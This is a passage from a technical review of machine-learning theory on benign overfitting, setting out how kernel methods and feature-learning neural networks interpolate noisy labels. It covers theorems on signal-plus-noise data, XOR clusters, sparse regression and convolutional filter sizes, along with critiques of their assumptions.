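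The test-error bound and the proof of near-zero training loss require incompatible step sizes. The bound requires a step size of at least about L⁻²(log m)^(−5/2), where m is the width, while the proof requires one of at most about n⁻³L⁻⁹m⁻¹. Zhu and colleagues therefore proved that lazy deep networks can be nearly optimal on noisy data and that they can fit noisy data, but not that a single network can do both.

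They also studied regression, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, n and d growing in proportion, and a target with finite norm under the tangent kernel. Their bound on the excess risk in this setting levels off at a constant multiple of σ². They call this benign overfitting, but a constant bound is equally consistent with tempered overfitting.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, aimed to prove the full result for regression. They trained only the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer, using gradient descent in infinitesimal steps, on inputs spread evenly over a sphere with labels between −1 and 1. According to their theorem, if the sample size n, input dimension d and network width m are large enough, the training error and the excess risk are both below any chosen level at the same point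 in training. The dimension has to grow only slightly faster than log n. If the target is essentially linear, n must be well above d and m well above d⁵. More complicated targets need larger n and m.

The proof has a serious gap. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix of tangent-kernel similarities to be at least n/(5d). Every diagonal entry is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and the smallest cannot be larger than that. The requirement is therefore impossible once n exceeds 2.5d, and the theorem assumes n much larger than d. The claim that a network fits its noisy labels in a time proportional to d, however many labels there are, depends on this requirement. The excess-risk half of the proof uses results from the same part of the argument, so it needs rechecking too.

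The theorem also doesn't cover every bounded target, although Park and colleagues state it that way. Their own calculation shows that this kernel's eigenvalues are zero on the odd components of degree three and above, so a target with such a component cannot meet the theorem's conditions.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, rules out the fast fitting. It proves that gradient descent with a fixed kernel needs an expected training time at least proportional to n, the number of training points, to fit a fixed fraction of the noise. A function of norm B can match independent noise only to an extent of about B/√n, so the norm must reach about √n to fit the noise. After training for time t, the norm is at most of order √t, so t must be at least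 of order n.

The 2025 paper also contains the most complete theorem for the strong version. It holds in any fixed dimension d ≥ 2, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and any bounded labels. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose width is polynomial in n, converges to an exact fit of its noisy labels, and its excess risk tends to zero as n grows. Training takes time of order n³, up to logarithmic factors.

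An unusual initialization makes this possible. A small fraction of the neurons start with ordinary Gaussian weights. The others are local, meaning that each is initially active only on a tiny cap of the sphere. The caps shrink as n grows, so each local neuron responds to at most one training point. When the training points are far enough apart, the table of similarities is then proportional to G + rI, where G comes from the Gaussian neurons and r is a positive constant. As with the spiky kernels of Haas and colleagues, the Gaussian neurons do ridge regression, and the local neurons fit what the regression leaves over.

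This is the purest example of the strong version, because the initialisation uses no labels and the network follows its initial kernel throughout training. But practical networks are not initialised this way. With an ordinary initialisation and d fixed, the kernel results of the previous section rule out benign overfitting for a network that stays lazy. Zhu and colleagues add that their method looks hard to extend beyond lazy training, which is not how people usually train networks.

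### A kernel rebuilt from its own predictions

The weak version needs an account of the kernel that training produces. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, proposed one for fully connected networks. It rests on the average gradient outer product of a predictor f,

$$G(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top ,$$

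a d × d matrix. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the prediction at x changes fastest, so G(f) is large in the input directions that matter to the predictor and small in those it ignores. For a single-index target f*(x) = g(w*·x), every gradient is a multiple of w*, and G(f*) has only that one direction.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that in a trained network G(f) captures much the same features as W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights. Part of this is automatic. The network sees its input only through W₁x, so it can be written f(x) = h(W₁x), and the chain rule gives

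$$G(f) = W_1^\top\Big[\frac1n\sum_i \nabla h(W_1x_i)\,\nabla h(W_1x_i)^\top\Big]W_1 .$$

Both matrices therefore act on the same set of input directions. The more important claim is that they also rank these directions the same way. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved equality in special cases, such as very wide networks with one hidden layer when only the first layer trains, and deep nonlinear networks after a single gradient step. For fully trained networks, the evidence is experimental.

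If G(f) contains what a network learns, a kernel machine can learn it too. Their recursive feature machine uses a Laplace kernel that measures distance through a matrix M,

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac1L\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)}\Big),$$

where L is now a width parameter. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel.
2. Fit kernel regression with K_M to the training labels.
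3. Compute the gradient of the fitted predictor at every training input, and replace M with the average gradient outer product.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new M, and repeat for a few rounds.

Each fit has a closed form. If the fits are ridgeless, the final predictor interpolates the labels, and for a given M it is an ordinary fixed-kernel method.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks and recursive machines to detect attributes such as lipstick or a smile in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The leading direction of M had a 0.999 correlation with that of W₁ᵀW₁. After they kept only the largest diagonal entries of M and refitted, the kernel machine beat the network on all six tasks in their main comparison, by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and the task is to read the central digit. The Laplace kernel classified 74.7% of test images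 correctly, the tangent kernel 79.4% and a deep network 84.4%. The tangent kernel with features from the recursive machine reached 84.7%.

On these tasks, a kernel machine that changed its kernel could gain the same advantage over a fixed kernel as a fully connected network. The results support the weak version's account of how networks learn features. They don't test its account of noise, because a match in accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show how much the mislabelled examples harm either model.

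### One gradient step

The other support for the weak version is a case where theorists can calculate the effect of the learned features. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) took a one-hidden-layer network with random weights, trained the first layer for one large-batch gradient step, and then fitted the output weights by ridge regression. The inputs were Gaussian, and n, d and m grew in proportion.

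Suppose that the network's initial output is negligible. The gradient step then moves neuron j by an amount proportional to

$$a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i ,$$

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If one replaces σ′ with its average value, every neuron moves along the same vector,

$$u = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i ,$$

and only the distance differs from neuron to neuron. The step therefore adds a single strong direction to the weight matrix. For a single-index target the average of u is c·w*, where c is the average slope of g. So the first layer turns towards the hidden direction after one step, unless c is zero, as it is when g is an even function such as a square.

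How much this helps depends on the step size. Ba and colleagues proved that after a small step, one can replace the new features with Gaussian variables of the same covariance, and the error of the ridge regression then follows from formulas like those of the previous section. The learned kernel has lower error than the random features it started from, but not lower than the best linear predictor. For a step about √m times larger, which changes the weights as much as the mean-field scaling does, they proved only an upper bound on the error. For some targets this bound is below the error of the best linear predictor and of a wide range of fixed kernels.

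### A kernel that has already seen its labels

One objection is that a learned kernel depends on the labels it is then used to fit, including their noise. Substituting its eigenvalues into the old formula does not remove this dependence.

With one gradient step, it is possible to calculate how much noise gets into the kernel. The direction u contains the term Σε_i x_i/n, whose squared length is about σ²d/n for inputs with d independent coordinates of variance one. For a linear target f*(x) = w*·x, with w* of length one, the squared cosine of the angle between u and w* is about

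$$\frac{1}{1+(d/n)(1+\sigma^2)} .$$

With ten examples per dimension, this is 0.91 for clean labels and 0.83 when σ² = 1, so the noise has tilted the feature. The tilt correlates the feature with the training noise. The average product of the noise ε_i and the new feature u·x_i is σ²d/n on the training data and zero on fresh data, so the feature already explains a little of the training noise before the model fits it.

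Ba and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the output weights on a fresh sample, independent of the one that shaped the first layer. Kernel theory then applies to the second fit, so this is a legitimate way to measure how good the learned features are. But even without a ridge, the predictor would interpolate only the second sample. The theorem does not cover a network that interpolates the same noisy labels that shaped its features, as happens in ordinary training. It also covers only a single step, whereas fitting noise takes many.

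Recursive feature machines do reuse their labels. In the first round the kernel is still fixed, so the predictor is a clean part plus a noise part, and so are its gradients. The cross terms between the two average to zero. If the inputs are equally likely in every direction, the noise part of the matrix has no preferred direction either, so on average

$$M = M_{\text{clean}} + \gamma\,\sigma^2 I$$

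for some positive γ that depends on the kernel and the data. Noise therefore gives weight back to the irrelevant directions, which the recursion is supposed to suppress. From the second round on, the kernel itself depends on the noise, and this simple split no longer holds.

Defenders of the weak version can reply that the contamination is small when data are plentiful. The learned kernel depends on the labels only through u and M, which are averages over the whole training set. However many labels there are, u has d entries and M has about d²/2. In the one-step calculation, the noise in the feature shrinks like d/n, whereas the extra error a tempered kernel incurs by interpolating does not shrink with n. With enough examples per dimension, the learned kernel would be nearly independent of any single label's noise, and the fixed-kernel formula should be nearly right. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training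 images of 3,072 numbers each, so d/n is about 0.06.

The reply works best if the features form early and then stop changing. A network that interpolates keeps training until it fits each noisy label, and the one-step analysis does not rule out further changes to the first layer during that time. Those later changes are driven by individual examples that the network still gets wrong, many of them mislabelled, so the argument from averages does not cover them. In the proportional limit that Ba and colleagues study, d/n does not shrink, and even the first step leaves a fixed amount of noise in the kernel.

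## The case that learned features make fitting noise harmless

A network can still predict well after its features have absorbed some label noise. Since 2022, theorists have proved for several simple kinds of data that networks trained outside the lazy regime can fit every wrong label and still make almost as few mistakes on new inputs as the best possible predictor. The proofs follow gradient descent step by step rather than relying on a kernel, and they track what the weights learn about the classes separately from what they memorise about single examples.

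### The signal-plus-noise model

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and inputs of the form

$$x = y^*\mu + \xi ,$$

where y* is the true class, μ is a fixed vector called the signal, and ξ is a random vector with d independent coordinates of standard deviation τ. Papers usually call ξ noise, but it has nothing to do with label noise, so "background" is a safer word. It is like the scenery behind an object in a photograph, which differs from picture to picture and carries no information about the class. The training label y equals y* except that, with a small probability p, it has the wrong sign. If the classes are well separated, the Bayes risk is about p.

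The proofs depend on different backgrounds being nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. The squared length of a background is about τ²d, while the inner product of two different backgrounds is about τ²√d in size. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.001 in a million dimensions. Each training example's background lies along a direction that barely overlaps with the others, and a network can store that example's label along it.

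### Two quantities that grow

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and fixed output weights, trained on the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Example i pulls on the weights with strength

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(y_i f(x_i))},$$

which is one half when the output is zero and shrinks as the network fits the example. Every update adds multiples of μ and of the training backgrounds ξ_i to each neuron's weights. So one can describe a neuron by its alignment A with the signal and its alignment B_i with each background. For a neuron with a positive output weight, one step of size α changes them by

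$$\Delta A = \frac{\alpha\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}} g_i - \sum_{\text{flipped}} g_i\Big),\qquad \Delta B_i = \frac{\alpha\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm}\,g_i .$$

The sums run over the examples that activate the neuron, and the second formula applies to those labelled +1. Correctly labelled examples raise A and flipped ones lower it, so A rises as long as flipped examples are a small minority and their individual effects on A are not much larger than the others'. Only example i changes B_i, and it does so in the same direction whether its label is right or wrong.

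Flipped examples could spoil this, because the network gets them wrong at first and their pulls might become far larger than the others. Proofs for the logistic loss show that the ratio between any two pulls stays below a constant throughout training, because when an example falls behind, its pull grows and its B_i rises faster until it catches up.

Training brings each B_i to order one, which is what fitting the labels takes. By then A has reached about n‖μ‖²/(τ²d), since n examples raised it together but each step was smaller by the factor ‖μ‖²/(τ²d). Constants aside, the output at a flipped training example is B_i in the direction of the wrong label minus A. At a new input, the signal contributes A in the right direction, and the n stored backgrounds contribute a sum of small terms with random signs, about √(n/d) in total. The network therefore fits the wrong labels and still classifies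 new inputs correctly if

$$\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{\tau^2 d} < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\tau^4 d} > 1 .$$

The first condition lets an example's own background outweigh the signal at that example. The second, which is the square of A divided by √(n/d), lets the signal outweigh the backgrounds everywhere else.

With 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, τ = 1 and a signal of length 10, A is about 0.1. A flipped example has an output of about 0.9 towards its wrong label. For a new input, the signal part of the output is 0.1 and the random part is about 0.03, so the network misclassifies roughly one new input in a thousand, not counting wrong test labels. The second ratio is 10. With a signal of length 3, A is 0.009, the random part is still about 0.03, and the second ratio is 0.08. The network then misclassifies about 39% of new inputs, although it fits the training labels equally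 well in both cases.

### The theorems

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for flipped labels. They trained the hidden layer of a network of any width, with a smoothed leaky ReLU (an activation that has a small positive slope for negative inputs). The training loss goes to zero, and with τ of order one the test error is at most

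$$p + 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{C d}\right)$$

for a constant C. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, as long as the share is small. If the flips are random, no method can do better except in the constant in the exponent. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n² log n and of order n‖μ‖². The network is not lazy: after a single step the weights have moved by at least a multiple of ‖μ‖ times their initial size, and they go on growing without limit because the logistic loss never reaches zero.

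Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each input into two patches, one with the signal and one with the background. Their activation is max(0, z)^q with q above 2, which makes training a race. A neuron's growth rate rises with its current alignment, so whichever alignment takes off first wins. The time to learn the signal is proportional to ‖μ‖^(−q), and the time to memorise a background is proportional to n(τ√d)^(−q). The outcome therefore depends on

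$$n\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\tau\sqrt d}\right)^{q},$$

up to logarithmic factors. If this is large, the test loss is close to zero, and if it is small, the test loss stays at a constant level. However, the data in this theorem contain no flipped labels. On the good side of the threshold the network hardly memorises the backgrounds at all, so the theorem is about which features win and does not show that memorising wrong labels is harmless.

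Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added the flipped labels and used the ordinary ReLU. When n‖μ‖⁴ is above a constant multiple of τ⁴d, the test error exceeds the flip probability p by an exponentially small amount. When it is below a smaller multiple, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The training loss goes to zero in both cases. They also trained such networks on 20 examples with a 10% chance of a flipped label, in 100 to 1,100 dimensions. With 100 dimensions and a signal of length 5, the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(τ⁴d) is 125, and the test error fell to the Bayes risk of 0.1 while the training loss went to zero. That run had fewer than n² = 400 dimensions, so benign overfitting can occur where the theorem does not apply.

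### How much the learned features contribute

Learned features may not be the reason that fitting the noise is harmless. With a single signal direction, a linear classifier, which uses fixed features, can also fit the flipped labels and reach a nearly optimal error. Frei and colleagues took their assumptions on sample size, dimension and signal from an earlier theorem that showed this for linear classifiers.

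A calculation by Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, points to the same conclusion. In the formula for kernel regression, how much fitting noise raises the error depends on v, the sum of the squared learnabilities divided by n, through the factor 𝓔₀ = 1/(1 − v). They proved that adding k directions of any strength to the features changes v by at most 3k/n. In the earlier example with b = 2 and 1,000 examples, v is one half, so ten new directions can only move the excess risk from σ² to between 0.89σ² and 1.13σ². They also tested networks after one large gradient step, the setting Ba and colleagues had studied. The largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance changed more than a hundredfold, while v changed by less than 0.04.

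So a few learned directions cannot by themselves turn tempered overfitting into benign overfitting. In the signal-plus-noise theorems, the learned direction gives the correct predictions, and the stored labels are harmless because there are many background directions. The 2026 bound assumes the features are fixed before the fit, so it does not cover features shaped by the same noisy labels.

The theorems are also about classification, where only the sign of the output matters. In the numerical case above, the network that was almost always right had an output of 0.1 on new inputs and close to 1 on training inputs, which would be a poor fit under squared error. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, quantify this error for linear regression without label noise, with one strong direction of variance γ that corresponds to ‖μ‖². Interpolation gives a low squared error only when n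 is much larger than d/γ, whereas the best predictor built from the same training inputs needs only n much larger than d/γ². With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the two thresholds are 500 and 5 examples. With 500 examples, the interpolator's squared error is still 0.25, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1.

### Flipped labels on XOR data

More persuasive evidence for learned features comes from data that no linear classifier can separate. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses two perpendicular signal directions of equal length, μ₁ and μ₂. Inputs of class +1 lie around μ₁ or −μ₁, and inputs of class −1 lie around μ₂ or −μ₂, which is the pattern of the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR). A linear function takes opposite values at μ₁ and −μ₁, so it must misclassify one of those two clusters. A small constant share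 of the training labels is wrong.

Xu and colleagues trained the hidden layer of a ReLU network with gradient descent from very small initial weights. After one step, the network fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and its test error is close to 50%. It keeps fitting all of them through step √n, but from about step n^0.01 onwards its test error on clean labels is at most exp(−Ω(n^2.01)), where Ω hides a constant, so it is practically zero. Researchers call this delay between fitting the training data and predicting well "grokking". Most earlier examples relied on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, but this network was trained without it.

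The first step fails for a simple reason. With tiny initial weights, each neuron becomes a sum of the labelled inputs y_i x_i that activated it. Summed over many neurons with random output signs, the network is approximately a multiple of

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x ,$$

which is a linear classifier. At a training input, that input's own term y_i‖x_i‖² outweighs all the others, because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the classifier fits every label. At a new input the contributions from the μ₁ and −μ₁ clusters nearly cancel.

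Individual neurons keep information about the clusters that the linear classifier loses. A ReLU neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a hyperplane, and by chance each neuron starts with slightly more active examples from one cluster than from the opposite one. Among neurons with positive output weights, those that lean towards μ₁ become more aligned with it in proportion to the number of steps t. Neurons with negative output weights gain alignment with μ₁ at about √(log n / n) times that rate. After enough steps, the positive neurons respond mainly to ±μ₁ and the negative ones to ±μ₂, which together give the correct rule. The network still stores each wrong label along its own background direction.

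The proof stops at √n steps because it requires the pulls of all examples to stay almost equal, and Xu and colleagues left open what happens afterwards. By then the network has fitted the labels, meaning that every output has the right sign, but the theorem does not show that the loss is close to zero. Later training might therefore still change the features.

### What a fixed kernel does on the same data

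Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks under the mean-field scaling had better sample-size guarantees on this distribution than networks under the NTK scaling. Their own conditions also allow a direct calculation. The training inputs are so close to orthogonal that the table of similarities K_n is nearly a multiple of the identity. Ridgeless regression then predicts approximately a multiple of Σ y_i K(x, x_i). For a ReLU network with fixed output weights, the tangent kernel expands as

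$$\Theta(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\left(\frac{u}{4}+\frac{u^2}{2\pi}+\dots\right),$$

where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The term in u gives the linear classifier that is right half the time. The term in u² does not distinguish μ₁ from −μ₁, so it gives the right answer. But the cosine between inputs from the same cluster is only about ‖μ‖²/d, which Xu and colleagues require to be less than 1/n². Opposite clusters nearly cancel in the linear term, leaving a sum of about √n·u, while the quadratic term adds up to about n·u². The quadratic term is therefore smaller by a factor of at least n^1.5, up to constants, and the tangent kernel predicts at chance. It would do so with clean labels too, so its failure is a failure to learn the target and has nothing to do with fitting noise.

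A better fixed kernel, (x·x′)², fits every wrong label and predicts almost perfectly. It has no linear term. A new input's similarity to each training example of its own class is about ‖μ‖⁴, while its similarity to each example of the other class is about d, which is smaller by a factor of more than n under the same conditions. A training input's similarity to itself, about d², outweighs its combined similarity to the other examples, about n‖μ‖⁴, so the kernel can also fit wrong labels. The XOR theorem shows that a network can find suitable features while it fits noise and that its own tangent kernel cannot, but it does not show that every kernel fixed in advance must do worse.

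### Later work

In 2025 and 2026, theorists loosened some of these assumptions, but usually by giving up noisy labels or the exact fit. In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) dropped the assumption of a gap between the classes. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the label is −sgn(x₁x₂), so many inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A ReLU network with both layers trained together learns this rule from about d examples, up to powers of log d, as its neurons form four groups aligned with the two diagonals and their opposites. A kernel that depends only on angles needs about d² examples to learn anything useful, because the lowest-degree part of the target is the product x₁x₂. But the labels are clean and every step uses fresh examples, so the network never interpolates a noisy training set. The guarantee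 is also weak. It bounds the expected loss by an unknown constant times 1/√(log log d), and the second factor is still above 0.6 when d is a million.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied the weak-signal side of the threshold. Their data have correct labels and two patches per input, and their network uses squared ReLU. Ordinary gradient descent drives the training loss to zero by memorising the backgrounds, and its test error is at least 24%. They then flipped a new small random share of the labels at every step. When the label of a memorised example flips, the update strongly reduces the memorisation, which therefore stays bounded. The signal keeps growing because all the examples contribute to it, and the test error becomes at most 2exp(−Cd/n²). However, the training loss stays at a constant level, so the network that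 predicts well has not fitted its data. The remedy for weak signals is therefore to prevent an exact fit, much as a ridge does for a kernel.

### Nearly orthogonal inputs

The main objection to these theorems is that they need far more dimensions than examples. The derivation above explains why. Each background overlaps with the other n − 1 by about 1/√d, and for these overlaps to stay small even if they all add up, n/√d must be small. Hence d has to exceed n². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is what the theorems require for 1,000 training examples:

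| Theorem | Order of d | With n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | n² | 1 million |
| Kou and colleagues | n² | 1 million |
| Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | m⁴n⁴ | at least 10¹² |
| Xu and colleagues | n^5.02 | about 10¹⁵ |

The last entry combines two of the conditions in the XOR theorem, that ‖μ‖² is at least of order n^0.51√d and that d is at least of order n²‖μ‖². By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as dimensions. Those images cannot be linearly independent, so no network can give each of them a direction in the input space that is orthogonal to all the other images but not to that one.

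George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, extended the theory to the hinge loss but kept this restriction. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero once an output is on the right side by a margin of one, so well-fitted examples stop pulling on the weights and the argument about balanced pulls fails. They instead counted how often correctly labeled and flipped examples update each neuron. Let γ be the signal's share of an input's squared length. Up to constants and logarithms, overfitting is benign when γ is between 1/√d and 1/n, and the test error is at least one eighth when γ is below 1/√(nd). When γ is between 1/n and about one over the number of flipped examples, the network predicts well and never fits the wrong labels, because the flipped examples stop activating any neuron and their gradient vanishes. The benign case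 still needs d of order n² log n, and George and colleagues call near-orthogonality restrictive and leave its removal to later work.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, brought the requirement down to d of order n. They stopped bounding each pair of backgrounds separately and looked at the whole n × d matrix of backgrounds. When d is a sufficiently large multiple of n, all its singular values lie between two positive constants, so no combination of backgrounds comes close to cancelling. They then showed that gradient descent on the hinge loss fits all the labels with weights not much larger than those of the best linear classifier. If k labels are flipped and the signal share γ is at least of order 1/k, the test error on clean labels is at most

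$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{d}{k}\right),$$

with a constant C that depends on the slope of the leaky ReLU. The reason is that weights that fit k wrong labels need a background part of squared length about k, which adds a random amount of about √(k/d) to the output at a new input.

A lower bound of the same form shows that the error does depend on d/k. With ten times as many dimensions as examples and 5% of the labels flipped, d/k is 200 at every sample size. The error is then tiny but does not go to zero as n grows, so the overfitting is tempered. It becomes benign only if the dimension grows faster than the number of wrong labels. The result also requires that a linear classifier can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. This always holds when d exceeds n and the backgrounds are random, but not for data like CIFAR-10 in pixel space.

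No one has made the same improvement for the XOR theorem, where the case for learned features is strongest. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on this distribution in which overfitting was less benign when the dimension was small relative to the sample size. None of these theorems covers a fixed dimension with a growing sample, the setting where kernel theory predicts that fitting noise does lasting harm.

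## The case that learned features make fitting noise more harmful

In the theorems for nearly orthogonal inputs, a network stores each wrong label along a background direction, where it hardly affects other predictions. This requires many directions that the network responds to but doesn't need for predicting the class. Feature learning tends to reduce their number, because a network that has learned the relevant directions responds less to the others.

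A method's inductive bias is its preference for some interpolating functions over others. The better this preference suits the target, the more accurately the method learns from clean labels, but the fewer spare directions it has for storing noise. If this is right, interpolating noisy labels should do the most harm to the methods whose bias best suits the task.

### Sparse linear regression

The trade-off is easiest to see in linear regression. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, studied inputs with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, where d is much larger than n. The target is the first coordinate. Many weight vectors w fit the labels exactly, and the researchers compared those with the smallest norm

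$$\|w\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |w_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

for different values of p between 1 and 2. With p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean norm, which has no preference for vectors with few nonzero weights. With p = 1 the preference is strong, and it is right for this target. From enough clean labels, the p = 1 interpolator recovers the target exactly.

Now suppose the labels are noisy. For p = 2, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and each has a squared length of about d, so the weights that fit the noise are about Σε_i x_i/d. Their squared length is nσ²/d, which is also the excess risk from the noise. With 100 examples in 5,000 dimensions, this is 0.02σ². But the interpolator also gives the first coordinate a weight of about 0.02 when the true weight is 1, so it learns almost none of the signal.

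For p = 1, the interpolator has at most n nonzero weights. Take labels that are pure noise. Each input coordinate has a chance correlation with the noise, and the largest of the d correlations is about σ√(2n log d). Therefore

$$n\sigma^2 \approx \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \;\le\; \|w\|_1\,\sigma\sqrt{2n\log d}.$$

The sum of absolute weights must be at least about σ√(n/(2 log d)). At most n weights are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least σ²/(2 log d). In 5,000 dimensions this bound is 0.06σ², three times the sum of squares for p = 2. In 500,000 dimensions the sum of squares for p = 2 drops to 0.0002σ², but for p = 1 it is still at least 0.04σ² because the solution still uses at most n weights.

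For a fixed p strictly between 1 and 2, Donhauser and colleagues proved that the excess risk is of order

$$\sigma^{4-2p}\,\frac{d^{2p-2}}{n^p} + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d}$$

when n and d are large enough and d is not too large a power of n. The first term comes from missing part of the target, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. The second comes from the noise, and the constant in front of it in their upper bound grows rapidly as p approaches 1. With d = n² and constant noise, the rates compare as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors in the third row. The lasso uses the p = 1 norm as a penalty and does not interpolate.

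| Method | Excess risk as n grows |
|---|---|
| Interpolation, p = 2 | constant |
| Interpolation, p = 1 | 1/log n |
| Interpolation, p = 1.1 | n^(−0.7) |
| Lasso with a tuned penalty | (log n)/n |

The preference for sparse weights gives the best rate in the table when the method doesn't have to fit the noise, and nearly the worst when it does. Simulations with 100 examples in 5,000 dimensions matched this, with the best p being 1 for clean labels and between 1 and 2 for noisy ones. The same shift occurred on a leukemia data set with 7,070 features and 72 samples when the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. They recommend regularization over interpolation for noisy data in practice.

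Donhauser and colleagues also tried a nonlinear method, the tangent kernel of a convolutional network, on 500 handwritten digits. With the original labels, the error rose with every added layer. With label noise, a medium depth was best. They interpret greater depth as a weaker inductive bias, but they base this only on the results with the original labels.

### Filter size in a convolutional kernel

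*Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar trade-off for kernels that compare two inputs window by window. Each window covers q neighbouring coordinates, where q is the filter size. The kernel can combine coordinates nonlinearly only if they lie in the same window, so a small filter builds in a strong assumption that the target is local. The inputs are random strings of +1 and −1, and the target in the main example is the product of the first two coordinates.

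Counting the available functions explains the result. About dq^(k−1) products of k coordinates fit within a window. Ridgeless regression learns the products of low degree, which are fewer than the n examples, and stores noise mainly in the next degree up, where they outnumber the examples. If N₁ is the number of products in the last degree it learns and N₂ the number in the next, the noise adds a variance of order

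$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{N_1}{n}+\frac{n}{N_2}\right).$$

This has the same form as the effective-rank bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Going up one degree multiplies the count by q, so N₂ = qN₁, and the variance cannot fall below about σ²/√q at any sample size. A smaller filter raises this floor, but it also leaves fewer products of two coordinates to choose from, so the kernel needs fewer samples to fit the right one. The squared bias is of order (dq/n)².

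Suppose that n grows like d², the noise variance shrinks like n^(−0.3), and q = d^β. The theorem then gives these error rates:

| Filter exponent β | Squared bias, interpolating | Variance, interpolating | Total, interpolating | Total, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | n^(−0.65) | n^(−0.325) | n^(−0.325) | n^(−0.45) |
| 0.60 | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) |
| 0.80 | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.20) |

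Above the threshold of β = 0.6, the bias dominates and a ridge penalty cannot improve the rate. Aerni and colleagues proved that the model with the best ridge penalty there has a training error below the noise level, which means it fits some of the noise. Below the threshold, the variance generally dominates and a ridge penalty helps.

"Harmful" in this work means worse than the best ridge regression with the same kernel. The interpolator with β = 0.35 is harmful, yet its error falls faster than that of the harmless one with β = 0.8. A strong and correct assumption can therefore still help when the method interpolates. The variance also rises and falls several times as the filter shrinks, because it depends on how close n is to one of the counts dq^(k−1).

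All of these kernels are fixed in advance, so the trade-off follows from kernel theory. It becomes an argument about feature learning only if a trained network resembles a kernel with a well-chosen filter. Nobody has proved this, although it is consistent with the weak claim that a trained network acts as a kernel method with a learned kernel.

### Trained convolutional networks

Aerni and colleagues tested the idea on networks that learn features. They generated 32 × 32 images with scattered circles or crosses, none larger than 5 × 5 pixels, and trained networks with one convolutional layer to tell the two shapes apart. Each network trained on 200 images and reached zero training error. Of the filter sizes tested, 5 × 5 gave the lowest test error with clean labels.

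With 20% of the labels flipped, networks with large filters did equally well whether they interpolated or stopped training at the best time. As the filter shrank, interpolation became increasingly worse than early stopping. At the best stopping time, the small-filter networks had fitted none of the flipped labels, while the large-filter ones had fitted all of them. Small-filter networks also have fewer weights, so the gap between interpolation and early stopping might only reflect their being close to the interpolation threshold. However, the gap remained when the convolutional layer was much wider.

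In a second experiment, they classified satellite photographs by land use with Wide Residual Networks, a standard type of deep image classifier. Of the 7,680 training labels, 20% were wrong. They strengthened the networks' bias towards rotational invariance by adding up to 12 rotated copies of each photograph. Adding one copy turned by 180 degrees was enough to make interpolation worse than early stopping. Without rotated copies, the best network had fitted more than half of the wrong labels.

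These experiments are the most direct evidence for the view that learned features make fitting noise more harmful, but they vary the architecture and the training data rather than the amount of feature learning, and they don't include a lazy version of each network. In the satellite experiment, every copy of a mislabelled photograph carries the same wrong label, so a network trained on 12 copies has to fit that label at 12 orientations. Part of the extra harm may come from this repetition. The networks may also have lost useful features late in training, which would produce a gap for a different reason.

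### Sparse features and smooth targets

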